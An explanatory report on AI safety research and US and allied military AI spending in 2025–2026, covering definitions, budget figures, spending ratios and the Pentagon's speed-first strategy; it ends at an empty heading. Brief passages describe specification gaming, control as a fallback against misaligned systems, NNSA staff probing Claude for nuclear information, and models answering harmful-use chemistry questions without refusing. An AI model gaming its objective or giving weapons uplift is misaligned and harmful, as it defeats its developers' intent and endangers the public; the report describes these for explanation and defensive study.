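# AI safety research and military AI spending: whether governments and developers can pursue both

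## What counts as AI safety research, military AI and weapons of mass destruction

AI safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to keep people from using them to cause a catastrophe. Military AI is AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies buy or build. The same governments and, increasingly, the same companies pay for both. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft pledged money to the Alignment Project, a safety research fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million, enough for some 60 projects. On 1 May the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI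 Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts give seven companies because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). AISI also lists Amazon Web Services among the Alignment Project's backers, so three of the eight companies support the fund. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backs the fund but is not one of the eight.

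Some agencies and documents also combine the two aims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's centre for testing AI models. In August 2026 NIST also announced a project that aims to use AI to raise production capacity for civilian and military drones tenfold in two years. A month later President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies promised to develop their most capable systems safely while preserving the American lead in AI.

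### Terms and institutions

Safety research includes alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It also includes evaluation, which tests what a model can and will do, and interpretability, which studies the computations inside it.

Military AI covers much more than weapons. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) sorted American military research into uncrewed vehicles, information processing, decision support and targeting. This research ranges from harmless software that helps a supply vehicle avoid obstacles to software that picks out a target and tracks it. Large platforms span several of these groups. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, combines intelligence, a picture of the battlefield and command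 functions. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, calls it the Pentagon's flagship AI platform.

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They overlap only partly with military AI, because most military AI has nothing to do with them and concerns about them can arise without any military involvement, as when a private person asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen.

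NIST's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and most documents use the old abbreviation, CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its position has since weakened. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a centre that has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. AISI studies cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

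The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early and speculative research for the Pentagon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, builds and maintains American nuclear warheads and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

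### Three meanings of "safety"

People who argue about AI safety and the military often use the word "safety" for different things.

Engineers call a system safe if it does not hurt people by failing. The military usually uses the word "assurance" for testing a system and gathering evidence that it is reliable enough for a stated use. One Army project in the CSET study develops software that keeps a group of vehicles in formation without GPS, on roads and over rough ground. Before soldiers travel alongside the vehicles, assurance means finding out how often, and in what conditions, the software loses the formation or fails to detect a ditch. Some engineers complain that AI researchers have stretched the word "safety" well beyond this engineering sense.

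Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. A model can run without a fault and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In specification gaming, for instance, a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems that the Alignment Project funds work on. The first is how to design systems that do not attempt actions dangerous to collective security. The second is how to stop such actions if a system attempts them anyway. Researchers usually call this second approach control, and it is a fallback in case alignment fails.

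Preventing misuse means keeping a system that works and follows instructions from helping someone do harm. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a filter built for this purpose. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent.

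Those figures are limited evidence of how the classifier performs in ordinary use. They imply that close to three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nuclear conversations of any sort are rare in ordinary traffic. The test may have included only a hundred or so harmless prompts, and raising no false alarms on a hundred prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. In live use, the classifier raised false alarms on conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations together and with more context, correctly classed them as harmless.

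A system that is safe in one sense may not be safe in others. For example, a drone's software might recognise tanks correctly in smoke and rain and attack only the targets its operator approves. The software is then reliable and does what its user intends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) still classes lethal autonomous weapons as misuse, because a system may work as designed while the danger lies in what a person wants from it. An army would answer that striking an enemy tank is the proper use of the drone. Testing the software cannot settle that disagreement, which is about who may use force and for what.

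The reverse case is a chatbot with a filter that blocks all help with nuclear weapons. The filter screens conversations but does not change the model's aims, so the chatbot could be badly misaligned and still give no help to a bomb-maker. For safety research, developers also deliberately make some models easier to misuse. NIST reports that they frequently supply its centre with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do.

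### Where AI touches weapons of mass destruction

AI can help a state design and maintain nuclear warheads. Weapons laboratories rely heavily on computer simulation to study how a warhead ages or how a changed design would behave, and machine learning can replace some of the slowest parts of those calculations. The users are governments that already have nuclear weapons, and the filters on public chatbots do not affect this work.

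Maven serves conventional operations. Nuclear command and control is a separate system of sensors, communications and procedures through which a national leader learns of an attack and orders a launch. AI could be used there to sort radar and satellite signals without being given authority over a launch. An error could still have serious consequences, because a leader may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. Safety in this setting mostly means safety in the engineering sense.

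The danger that frontier developers and the government institutes discuss most is that a model will help people or groups without a state weapons programme. Researchers measure this as "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows. DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with CAISSI and released in October 2026, consists of 600 expert-written chemistry questions, all with both legitimate and harmful uses. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67 per cent, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. They also refused no more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, which is more worrying than the answers themselves because refusal is meant to be a safeguard.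 Answering such a question is not in itself a failure, since the procedures are ordinary laboratory work and a correct answer on paper is some distance from a weapon.

The remaining overlap is in safeguards against that help, which include training a model to refuse, filtering its conversations and testing both before release. The people who build these safeguards need to know what dangerous help looks like, and weapons agencies hold much of that knowledge. The NNSA had to prepare its list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic could not show the agency its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on artificial prompts.

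### Why budgets resist comparison

Governments don't have one budget line for AI safety and another for military AI, so readers can't compare the two to judge how seriously a government takes safety. Armed forces pay for AI inside larger programmes for vehicles, sensors and networks, some of which are secret, and safety has no budget code.

The CSET study shows how much an estimate of military AI research spending depends on the counting method. It used the public budget books for fiscal year 2020 from the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, and covered only basic, applied and advanced research, which leaves out the purchase of finished systems. The books divide this research into 143 programme elements, which contain 674 projects, which in turn contain 2,312 smaller items that the study calls components. The researchers searched the descriptions at each level for terms such as "machine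 learning" and "object recognition", then added up the money in three ways. The first total counts every component whose description matches. The second counts every programme element whose description matches, including everything inside it. The third, the maximum, adds to the second any matching projects and components found elsewhere.

| AI research, fiscal years 2018–2020 ($ billion, rounded) | By component | By programme element | Maximum |
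|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Navy | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Army | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Air Force | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the rows | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

The first two sums agree almost exactly, but only by coincidence. Counting by programme element nearly doubles DARPA's figure and cuts the Navy's by more than 40 per cent. It can also overcount, as with an Air Force programme for university research, worth $1.15 billion over seven years, that matched the search as a whole although none of its six components did. Counting by component avoids that mistake but misses projects that do not break down their costs. Programme managers may also have added fashionable words to their descriptions. Konaev and colleagues advise treating the figures more as a sign of priorities than as sums of money.

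The total also depends on what counts as AI. For fiscal year 2021 the Pentagon requested $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy, so counting autonomy as AI makes the total about three times as large. Comparisons with civilian spending have the same problem. In *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, a talk based on a history of Pentagon AI spending, Chaudhry says that defence receives either 20 or 50 times more government AI money, depending on the calculation.

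Safety work is even harder to find. The CSET researchers came closest when they searched for the word "trust" in connection with soldiers who work alongside machines, and found it in 11 of the 287 AI components. This is weak evidence of neglect, since a project can test its system thoroughly without using the word. Other safety work is done where few people would look for it. Staff at NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads, spent a year probing Claude. That was safety research by any definition, but its cost, if it appears anywhere, is in that agency's budget. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims because its work is sensitive.

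American records have recently become harder to search. An executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The legal definition is unchanged for now, and older documents keep the old words, so a search that spans the change needs both sets of terms. The Pentagon's central AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and Vincent found that its website now names only two officials.

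### Three views of the combination

Those who put speed first argue that the greatest danger is a rival leading in AI, and that a country should not let safety work slow it down. Others argue that military strength and safety research support each other, because armed forces need reliable systems and a country with a secure lead has time to be cautious. Critics of both views argue that arms competition undoes the gains from safety research by pushing governments and developers to deploy sooner and abandon limits they had promised to keep.

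## What governments spend on military AI, nuclear weapons and AI safety

An American budget figure can describe money at several stages. The President requests a sum. Congress may authorise programmes in the annual defence policy act, but it provides the money through separate appropriations acts, and a figure counts as enacted only once those pass. The department then obligates the money by signing contracts and pays the bills afterwards, sometimes years later. Most of the large figures for American military AI that circulated in 2026 were requests for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

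### The American request

For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone work, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The book also lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.

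Of the $58.5 billion, the department wanted $46.0 billion for what it calls a sovereign AI arsenal, meaning government-owned data centres and processors. It also wanted $6.8 billion to put AI into existing platforms and office systems, $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion for AI research. These items add up to $57.3 billion, and the public breakdown does not account for the remaining $1.2 billion.

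The figure that drew most attention was the 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon body set up in 2025 to find, test and field large numbers of uncrewed systems. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the whole request for military research and development at $343.7 billion, so the group would have received nearly a sixth of it.

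DAWG's $54.6 billion and the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems cover different things, but both are linked to a programme called Drone Dominance, for which the department sought $53.6 billion. Of that, $39.2 billion was for uncrewed systems and is also counted in the $54.0 billion, while $14.4 billion was for shooting drones down and is also counted in the counter-drone line. DAWG's figure seems to be all of Drone Dominance plus about $1 billion of ordinary funding, which is the base budget that 3DPrint.com's *Top DAWG & SAWC* gives for the group. The four headline figures for AI, autonomous systems, Drone Dominance and DAWG add up to $220.7 billion, but the total is about $127 billion when each dollar is counted once.

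Officials used the same method to reach the "more than $70 billion" for drones and counter-drone weapons that they announced in April. They added $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance to $21 billion for other drone and counter-drone work, for a total of $74.6 billion. The Overview Book's lines for autonomous systems and counter-drone work add up to the same total.

Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports a request of $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal initiative", and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports $4.2 billion for buying sovereign AI infrastructure. Both descriptions closely match the $46.0 billion item, and the $4.2 billion is probably its procurement share, so neither sum should be added to it. The two totals for the whole defence budget, $1.45 trillion and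 $1.5 trillion, differ because the smaller is only the Department of War's own request. The larger, which the comptroller gave in the department's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, is for national defence, a category that includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy.

Much of the money for autonomy would not buy AI in the strict sense. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides Drone Dominance into five parts: $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems, $13.5 billion for supply in contested areas, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for training and supporting operators. Collaborative autonomy, the part closest to AI research, makes up about 8 per cent of the total.

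### How much depended on one bill

Nearly all of the increase depended on a budget reconciliation bill that did not yet exist when the Pentagon sent its request. The $1.45 trillion consisted of $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, which Congress appropriates every year, and $350 billion in mandatory money, which the department assumed Congress would provide through reconciliation. Reconciliation bills cannot be filibustered, so they need only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans had used the procedure in 2025 to give the Pentagon about $150 billion.

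| $ billion | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027, requested | Of which reconciliation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 1,009.1 (enacted) | 1,450.0 | 350.0 | 24% |
| AI and joint command and control | – | 58.5 | 46.0 | 79% |
| Autonomous systems | 13.4 (requested) | 54.0 | 39.2 | 73% |
| Counter-drone systems | 3.1 (requested) | 20.6 | 14.4 | 70% |
| DAWG | 0.2 (received) | 54.6 | about 53.6 | 98% |

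*The rows overlap and should not be added.*

AI and autonomy therefore depended on the bill far more than the rest of the defence budget did. The Pentagon argued that one-time money would let it quickly make large investments in new technology. The Republican-led appropriations committees in both chambers disliked the plan. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects that companies will not build factories on the basis of a single payment. It adds that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. Even enacted figures can therefore be much higher than actual spending.

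The bill then stalled. In July the House narrowly passed a budget outline with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly for the war with Iran, according to *Trump Tells Senate GOP to Move $350B Military Bill "IMMEDIATELY"* (DeStefano). Republicans lost both chambers in the November elections. Trump pressed the Senate to pass the full $350 billion before the new Congress sits in January, but House Republicans told Axios that the package had no chance of passing without matching spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Senate leaders still described the package as an option.

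The ordinary appropriations were also late. None of the 12 spending bills for fiscal year 2027 had become law by 30 November (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*). A stopgap act signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. At its 2026 rate, DAWG would receive about $45 million for the first ten weeks of the fiscal year, unless the act makes an exception for the group. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards another stopgap, which might also carry the defence policy act (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The White House wants the next stopgap to last until 31 March. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026), a law firm's summary of the White House's requested exceptions, mentions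 submarines, munitions and missile defence but neither DAWG nor AI infrastructure.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither the $54.6 billion nor the $58.5 billion. The pending bills suggest it might accept much less. The House committee's bill gives DAWG $1 billion. The Senate committee's Republicans moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular bill, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that only an additional $3 billion of the bill's money is for DAWG. Most of the rest pays for munitions, missile defence and aircraft. DAWG may not continue in its present form. In October an assistant secretary announced that a new task force under Special Operations Command would absorb it, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

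### Nuclear forces

Funding for nuclear weapons is steadier. The Pentagon requested $71.4 billion for its nuclear forces in fiscal year 2027, and its list of what reconciliation would pay for has no section for them. The Overview Book also tracks 12 nuclear programmes over three years, including submarines, bombers, missiles and satellites that warn of an attack. Together they received $27.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $41.4 billion in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $46.1 billion for 2027. Enacted funding rose by almost 50 per cent from 2025 to 2026, though part of the increase came from the 2025 reconciliation act. The 2027 request would raise funding for the Columbia-class submarine from $11.8 billion to $16.2 billion and cut funding for the B-21 bomber from $10.1 billion to $6.1 billion.

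These figures exclude warheads, which the NNSA pays for from a different appropriations bill. Its weapons account received about $19 billion in fiscal year 2025. In April 2025, the Congressional Budget Office, which counts both departments' spending, projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034, or about $95 billion a year.

### American money for safety research

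The civilian safety budget is much smaller. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 to set up the testing centre now called CAISI, and the centre's current budget seems to be about the same. The Associated Press reported that it was an eighth of the budget of the UK's AISI, which AISI gave as £66 million a year in 2025. An eighth of that is about £8 million, or $11 million.

Other federal safety work is spread across several agencies. NIST also writes standards and measurement methods for AI, some of which concern safety. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research, opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, with part of the money coming from a private foundation. DARPA has paid for years of work on making AI reliable and resistant to attack, but through separate programmes, so any total for assurance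 depends on which programmes are included. The Pentagon's request for $2.2 billion of AI research presumably also contains some assurance work that isn't labelled as such.

By a generous estimate, the American government might therefore spend tens of millions of dollars a year on civilian AI safety, plus an unknown military amount that could be larger. Most of the military spending probably goes to safety in the engineering sense, with little for alignment.

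### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain spends far less than the United States on arms and several times more on its AI safety institute, AISI. AISI's budget is £66 million a year, and the Alignment Project has a further £27 million, some of it from outside backers. In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised £15 billion for the nuclear warhead programme during the current parliament and more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which will use AI and other software to connect sensors with weapons. Spread over five years, the warhead money comes to about £3 billion a year, some 45 times AISI's budget. The new submarines that will carry the warheads are not included and cost more than the warheads. Actual spending in any one year may differ from these commitments.

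China publishes a single figure for its defence budget and no total for military AI. For 2024 the government announced a budget of about $230 billion, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion after adding items that the official budget leaves out. The most careful public estimate of military AI spending relies on data from 2020. CSET researchers examined more than 66,000 procurement notices that Chinese military units and state defence companies published that year, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and concluded that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it. The method misses secret contracts and research done inside the military, and the data predate the current generation of AI models, so the true figure today could be several times higher.

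Estimates of Chinese nuclear spending are even weaker. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put it at $12.5 billion for 2024, which is 4 per cent of the Stockholm institute's total, so the figure depends on both an assumed share and another estimate. China also has government-backed AI safety institutions, but without a published budget for them, a Chinese ratio isn't worth calculating.

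The European Union has no nuclear weapons, and its member states pay for most of their own defence. It funds military research mainly through the European Defence Fund, which has about €7.3 billion for the seven years to 2027. A modest part of that goes to AI. The EU acts mostly as a regulator on AI safety, and its AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military use. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The salaries of the officials who enforce the Act are also a form of safety spending, though not research spending.

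### Developers and philanthropists

Much safety research happens inside the companies that build the models, and they do not publish comparable accounts of what it costs, but the number of people working on it gives a rough idea. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety worldwide, some 600 of them on technical research. The field has probably grown since. Assuming each person costs an employer between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, the total for 1,100 people is between $330 million and $550 million. This leaves out computing, which can cost a frontier developer more than the researchers do.

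Philanthropy pays for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million in technical safety grants. That is about four times the yearly budget of the American testing centre.

### One ratio worked through

The spending comparison with the firmest numbers is between American nuclear modernisation and the government's AI testing centre. The 12 nuclear programmes received $41.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, while the centre has about $10 million, a ratio of roughly 4,100 to 1.

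The numerator omits the warheads and most of the cost of running the existing forces. Adding the NNSA's $19 billion raises the ratio to about 6,000. The denominator omits other agencies' safety work, including the year that NNSA staff spent testing Claude, and all work funded by developers and donors. Using $330 million as the denominator instead cuts the ratio to about 125, but this compares one country's weapons with the whole world's safety researchers. A submarine needs a reactor and thousands of tons of steel, while safety research needs mainly salaries and computing time, so equal effort would still require different sums.

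Ratios for military AI depend even more on the choice of figure. The ratio of the $58.5 billion request to the centre's $10 million is 5,850 to 1. Leaving out the money that depended on reconciliation reduces it to 1,250 to 1. Using the $225.9 million that DAWG received in fiscal year 2026 reduces it to about 23 to 1. The first ratio does not describe actual American spending because it compares a request with a budget.

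### Whether budgets reveal beliefs

Critics often cite ratios of this size to accuse officials of holding inconsistent beliefs. Officials sometimes describe advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war. Critics argue that if these officials spend thousands of times more on nuclear forces than on making AI safe, they must either believe the danger from AI is thousands of times smaller or not mean what they say. This argument assumes that a sensible government spends on each threat in proportion to its size.

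Economists would reject that assumption. A government that wants to reduce total harm should spend each additional dollar where it prevents the most harm, until the last dollar in each field prevents the same amount. A simple model illustrates how much budgets can differ under this rule. Let *L* be the expected yearly harm from a threat if the government spends nothing, and suppose that spending *x* reduces this to *L*·e^(−*x*/*s*). The constant *s* measures how expensive the threat is to reduce; spending *s* cuts the harm by a little under two thirds. The next dollar then prevents (*L*/*s*)·e^(−*x*/*s*) dollars of harm. If the government stops when that falls to one dollar, it spends *x* = *s*·ln(*L*/*s*).

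In a hypothetical case, a military threat and an AI threat each have an expected harm of $10 trillion a year. The assumed cost *s* is $300 billion for the military threat, because deterrence needs fleets and armies, and $100 million for AI, because research is cheap. The formula gives about $1.05 trillion for defence and $1.15 billion for AI safety. The government therefore spends over 900 times more on defence than on AI safety, even though it believes the two threats are equally bad. The spending ratio alone doesn't show how it compares their size.

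This answers the accusation as stated, but it does little to justify the present safety budget. In the same example, the right amount for AI safety is over 100 times what the American testing centre receives. At $10 million, the next dollar would prevent about $90,000 of harm. For $10 million to be the right amount with the same *s*, the expected harm from AI would have to be about $110 million a year, which is less than many industrial accidents cost. A government could still defend the present budget if it believed that extra money would achieve very little. It may be right, since the field has few experienced researchers and a sudden increase in grants could pay for weak work, but officials would need to defend this as a claim about research.

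A government may also hold back from funding AI safety research because it expects others to pay. Developers have commercial reasons to make their models reliable, and a published method for aligning a model helps every country, unlike a submarine, which serves the country that owns it. Each government can therefore fear AI and still wait for someone else to fund the research. Governments would then be failing to cooperate, and a larger estimate of the danger would not necessarily change that.

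Another weakness of the accusation is that budgets come out of bargaining between people who disagree. For 2027, the White House requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, the House committee offered $1 billion and the Senate committee's Republicans added $3 billion. The request was about 240 times what the group had received a year before, but no official argued that the threat had grown by that much. If spending does not track belief even for a programme that the President strongly supports, it is a poor guide to what the government thinks about alignment.

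### Whether military money displaces safety money

Military spending could crowd out safety research, or both could grow because the same events alarm the people who pay for them. Direct displacement seems unlikely in the United States because the money comes through separate bills. The defence bill funds DAWG, the energy and water bill funds the NNSA, and the bill that covers the Commerce Department funds the testing centre. Cutting DAWG would not free money for the centre unless congressional leaders also moved money between bills. Scarcity does not explain the centre's small budget either, since the $1.2 billion missing from the public breakdown of the AI request would fund it for more than a century.

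Displacement is easier to find inside the Pentagon. Its 2027 request saves $1.5 billion on science and technology, partly by dropping research that is not specific to defence and that companies will probably fund. The department does not list the projects, but general work on AI reliability could fit that description. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the Iran war also drained the operating accounts from which commands buy AI software. In June the President had ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster, with assurance as one of four pillars. The emergency request that followed was for $67.1 billion for defence, with nothing set aside specifically for such software. Lackey's company sells this software and would gain from a dedicated fund, but the absence of one is a matter of record. Here one kind of military spending reduced the money available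 for another, and any assurance work that came with the software would have suffered too.

The trends differ by country. In the United States, enacted Pentagon funding rose 17 per cent between fiscal years 2025 and 2026 and nuclear modernisation funding rose much faster, while the testing centre's budget has stayed near its 2024 level of $10 million. If shared alarm about AI were driving both military and safety spending, the centre's budget should have grown too. In Britain, both kinds of spending have grown. The government created what became AISI in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and in 2025 it promised to raise defence spending to 2.5 per cent of national income by 2027. Ministers chose to fund the defence increase from the overseas aid budget and spared the safety institute.

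Evidence from two countries over two or three years cannot establish a general rule, and Congress has not yet enacted the period's largest increase in military AI spending. If it enacts something close to that increase, the first shortage may be of engineers. The testing centre, the developers and the Pentagon's contractors all recruit from the same small group, and the centre has the least to offer them.

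## The case for putting speed first

Officials who want the American military to adopt AI faster do not deny that AI is risky, but they argue that delay is usually the greater risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that unless the United States keeps a dominant technological advantage, its service members "will pay the price in combat" (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

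Michael said that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, or training cheap copies on the originals' answers. The developers could strip the safeguards from the copies and use them as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. The Communist Party could direct the country's AI industry to build whatever it wanted, and Chinese intelligence could use AI to push further into American phone networks. American alignment research would not prevent any of this, because the systems would belong to someone else.

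On this view, safety work that slows the military down also creates risks. A month of extra testing might remove a fault from a targeting system, but it also leaves troops with whatever they had before for another month and gives a rival time to catch up.

### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) made this view official policy in a memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

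Hegseth did not define "alignment." The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the word as AI researchers do, as a property of the systems. In a bureaucracy, it can also mean agreement among offices. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, from three days after the memorandum, gives that reading some support, because he complains about committee cycles that last months and years just before he repeats the trade-off. He may therefore have been telling officials to act before everyone had signed off. Under either reading, the memorandum's orders put speed ahead of checks.

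Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. The department is to treat the ability to meet that schedule as a primary criterion when it buys models. He argued that models improve too quickly for forces to work with ones that are months or years old.

He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, which are the department's own rules rather than ones imposed by Congress. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, is one of these, so under the memorandum's wording the board could waive parts of it. Michael told the senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because the technology and the threats have changed.

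The memorandum lists testing among possible "blockers", along with data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. Officials are to eliminate whatever in these areas inhibits rapid fielding, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Hegseth did not abolish testing, and NSPM-11, the President's June order to the security agencies, also calls for assurance. But under the memorandum, testers must now show that a check is worth the time it takes.

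The last of these orders gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Commercial developers normally attach a usage policy that rules out some applications. Michael told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do" in one such contract, including planning strikes. At the hearing he gave missile defence as an example. A space-based interceptor would need to hit a hypersonic missile within about 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys, and the contract prohibited using the model to direct interceptions.

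Supporters of the clause also make a constitutional argument. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) objects that usage limits give a few unaccountable companies "effective veto power" over national defence. Under the clause, Congress, the courts and the department's own lawyers decide what the military may do with a model. That answers who should set moral limits, but developers sometimes exclude a use because the model is not good enough for it, and the clause removes those limits too. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts tension with the safety guardrails in companies' products. Michael said that seven of eight companies had accepted the terms by May; Anthropic's refusal led to a long dispute.

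### The Navy's strategy and GenAI.mil

In July 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, signed a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence" for the Navy and Marine Corps. The Decoder reports that the strategy repeats the trade-off between moving slowly and accepting imperfect alignment. The strategy's main measure of success is "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response based on it. An "AI War Council" is to approve in advance the changes to data sharing, classification and AI deployment that commanders could make in wartime. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), Cao justified the need for speed by citing the hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that naval forces had defeated in 2026.

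Deciding on wartime exceptions in peacetime has a safety advantage, since a council with time to think will probably choose better than a commander under attack. Another part of the plan, the pledge in the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", is harder to defend on safety grounds. A ship's officers know their mission best, but they may not know that the same AI model failed on another ship last week.

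The clearest result of the push for speed so far is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives department staff access to commercial chatbots. About 80,000 people in the department used AI when the platform opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that it had more than a million users within about two months. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026).

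These figures count everyone who has ever used the platform. The Decoder gives 1.5 million *daily* users for June, which can't be right. The Department of War reported tens of millions of prompts from over 1.6 million people in the first six months, or between 12 and 60 prompts per person, so most of them were occasional users. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of up to 2 million users a week. That would require everyone who had ever tried the platform to use it every week, plus 300,000 new users within a month.

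The platform also shows how hard the 30-day target is to meet. In his January speech, Hegseth said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. Grok arrived at the end of August, along with ChatGPT.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

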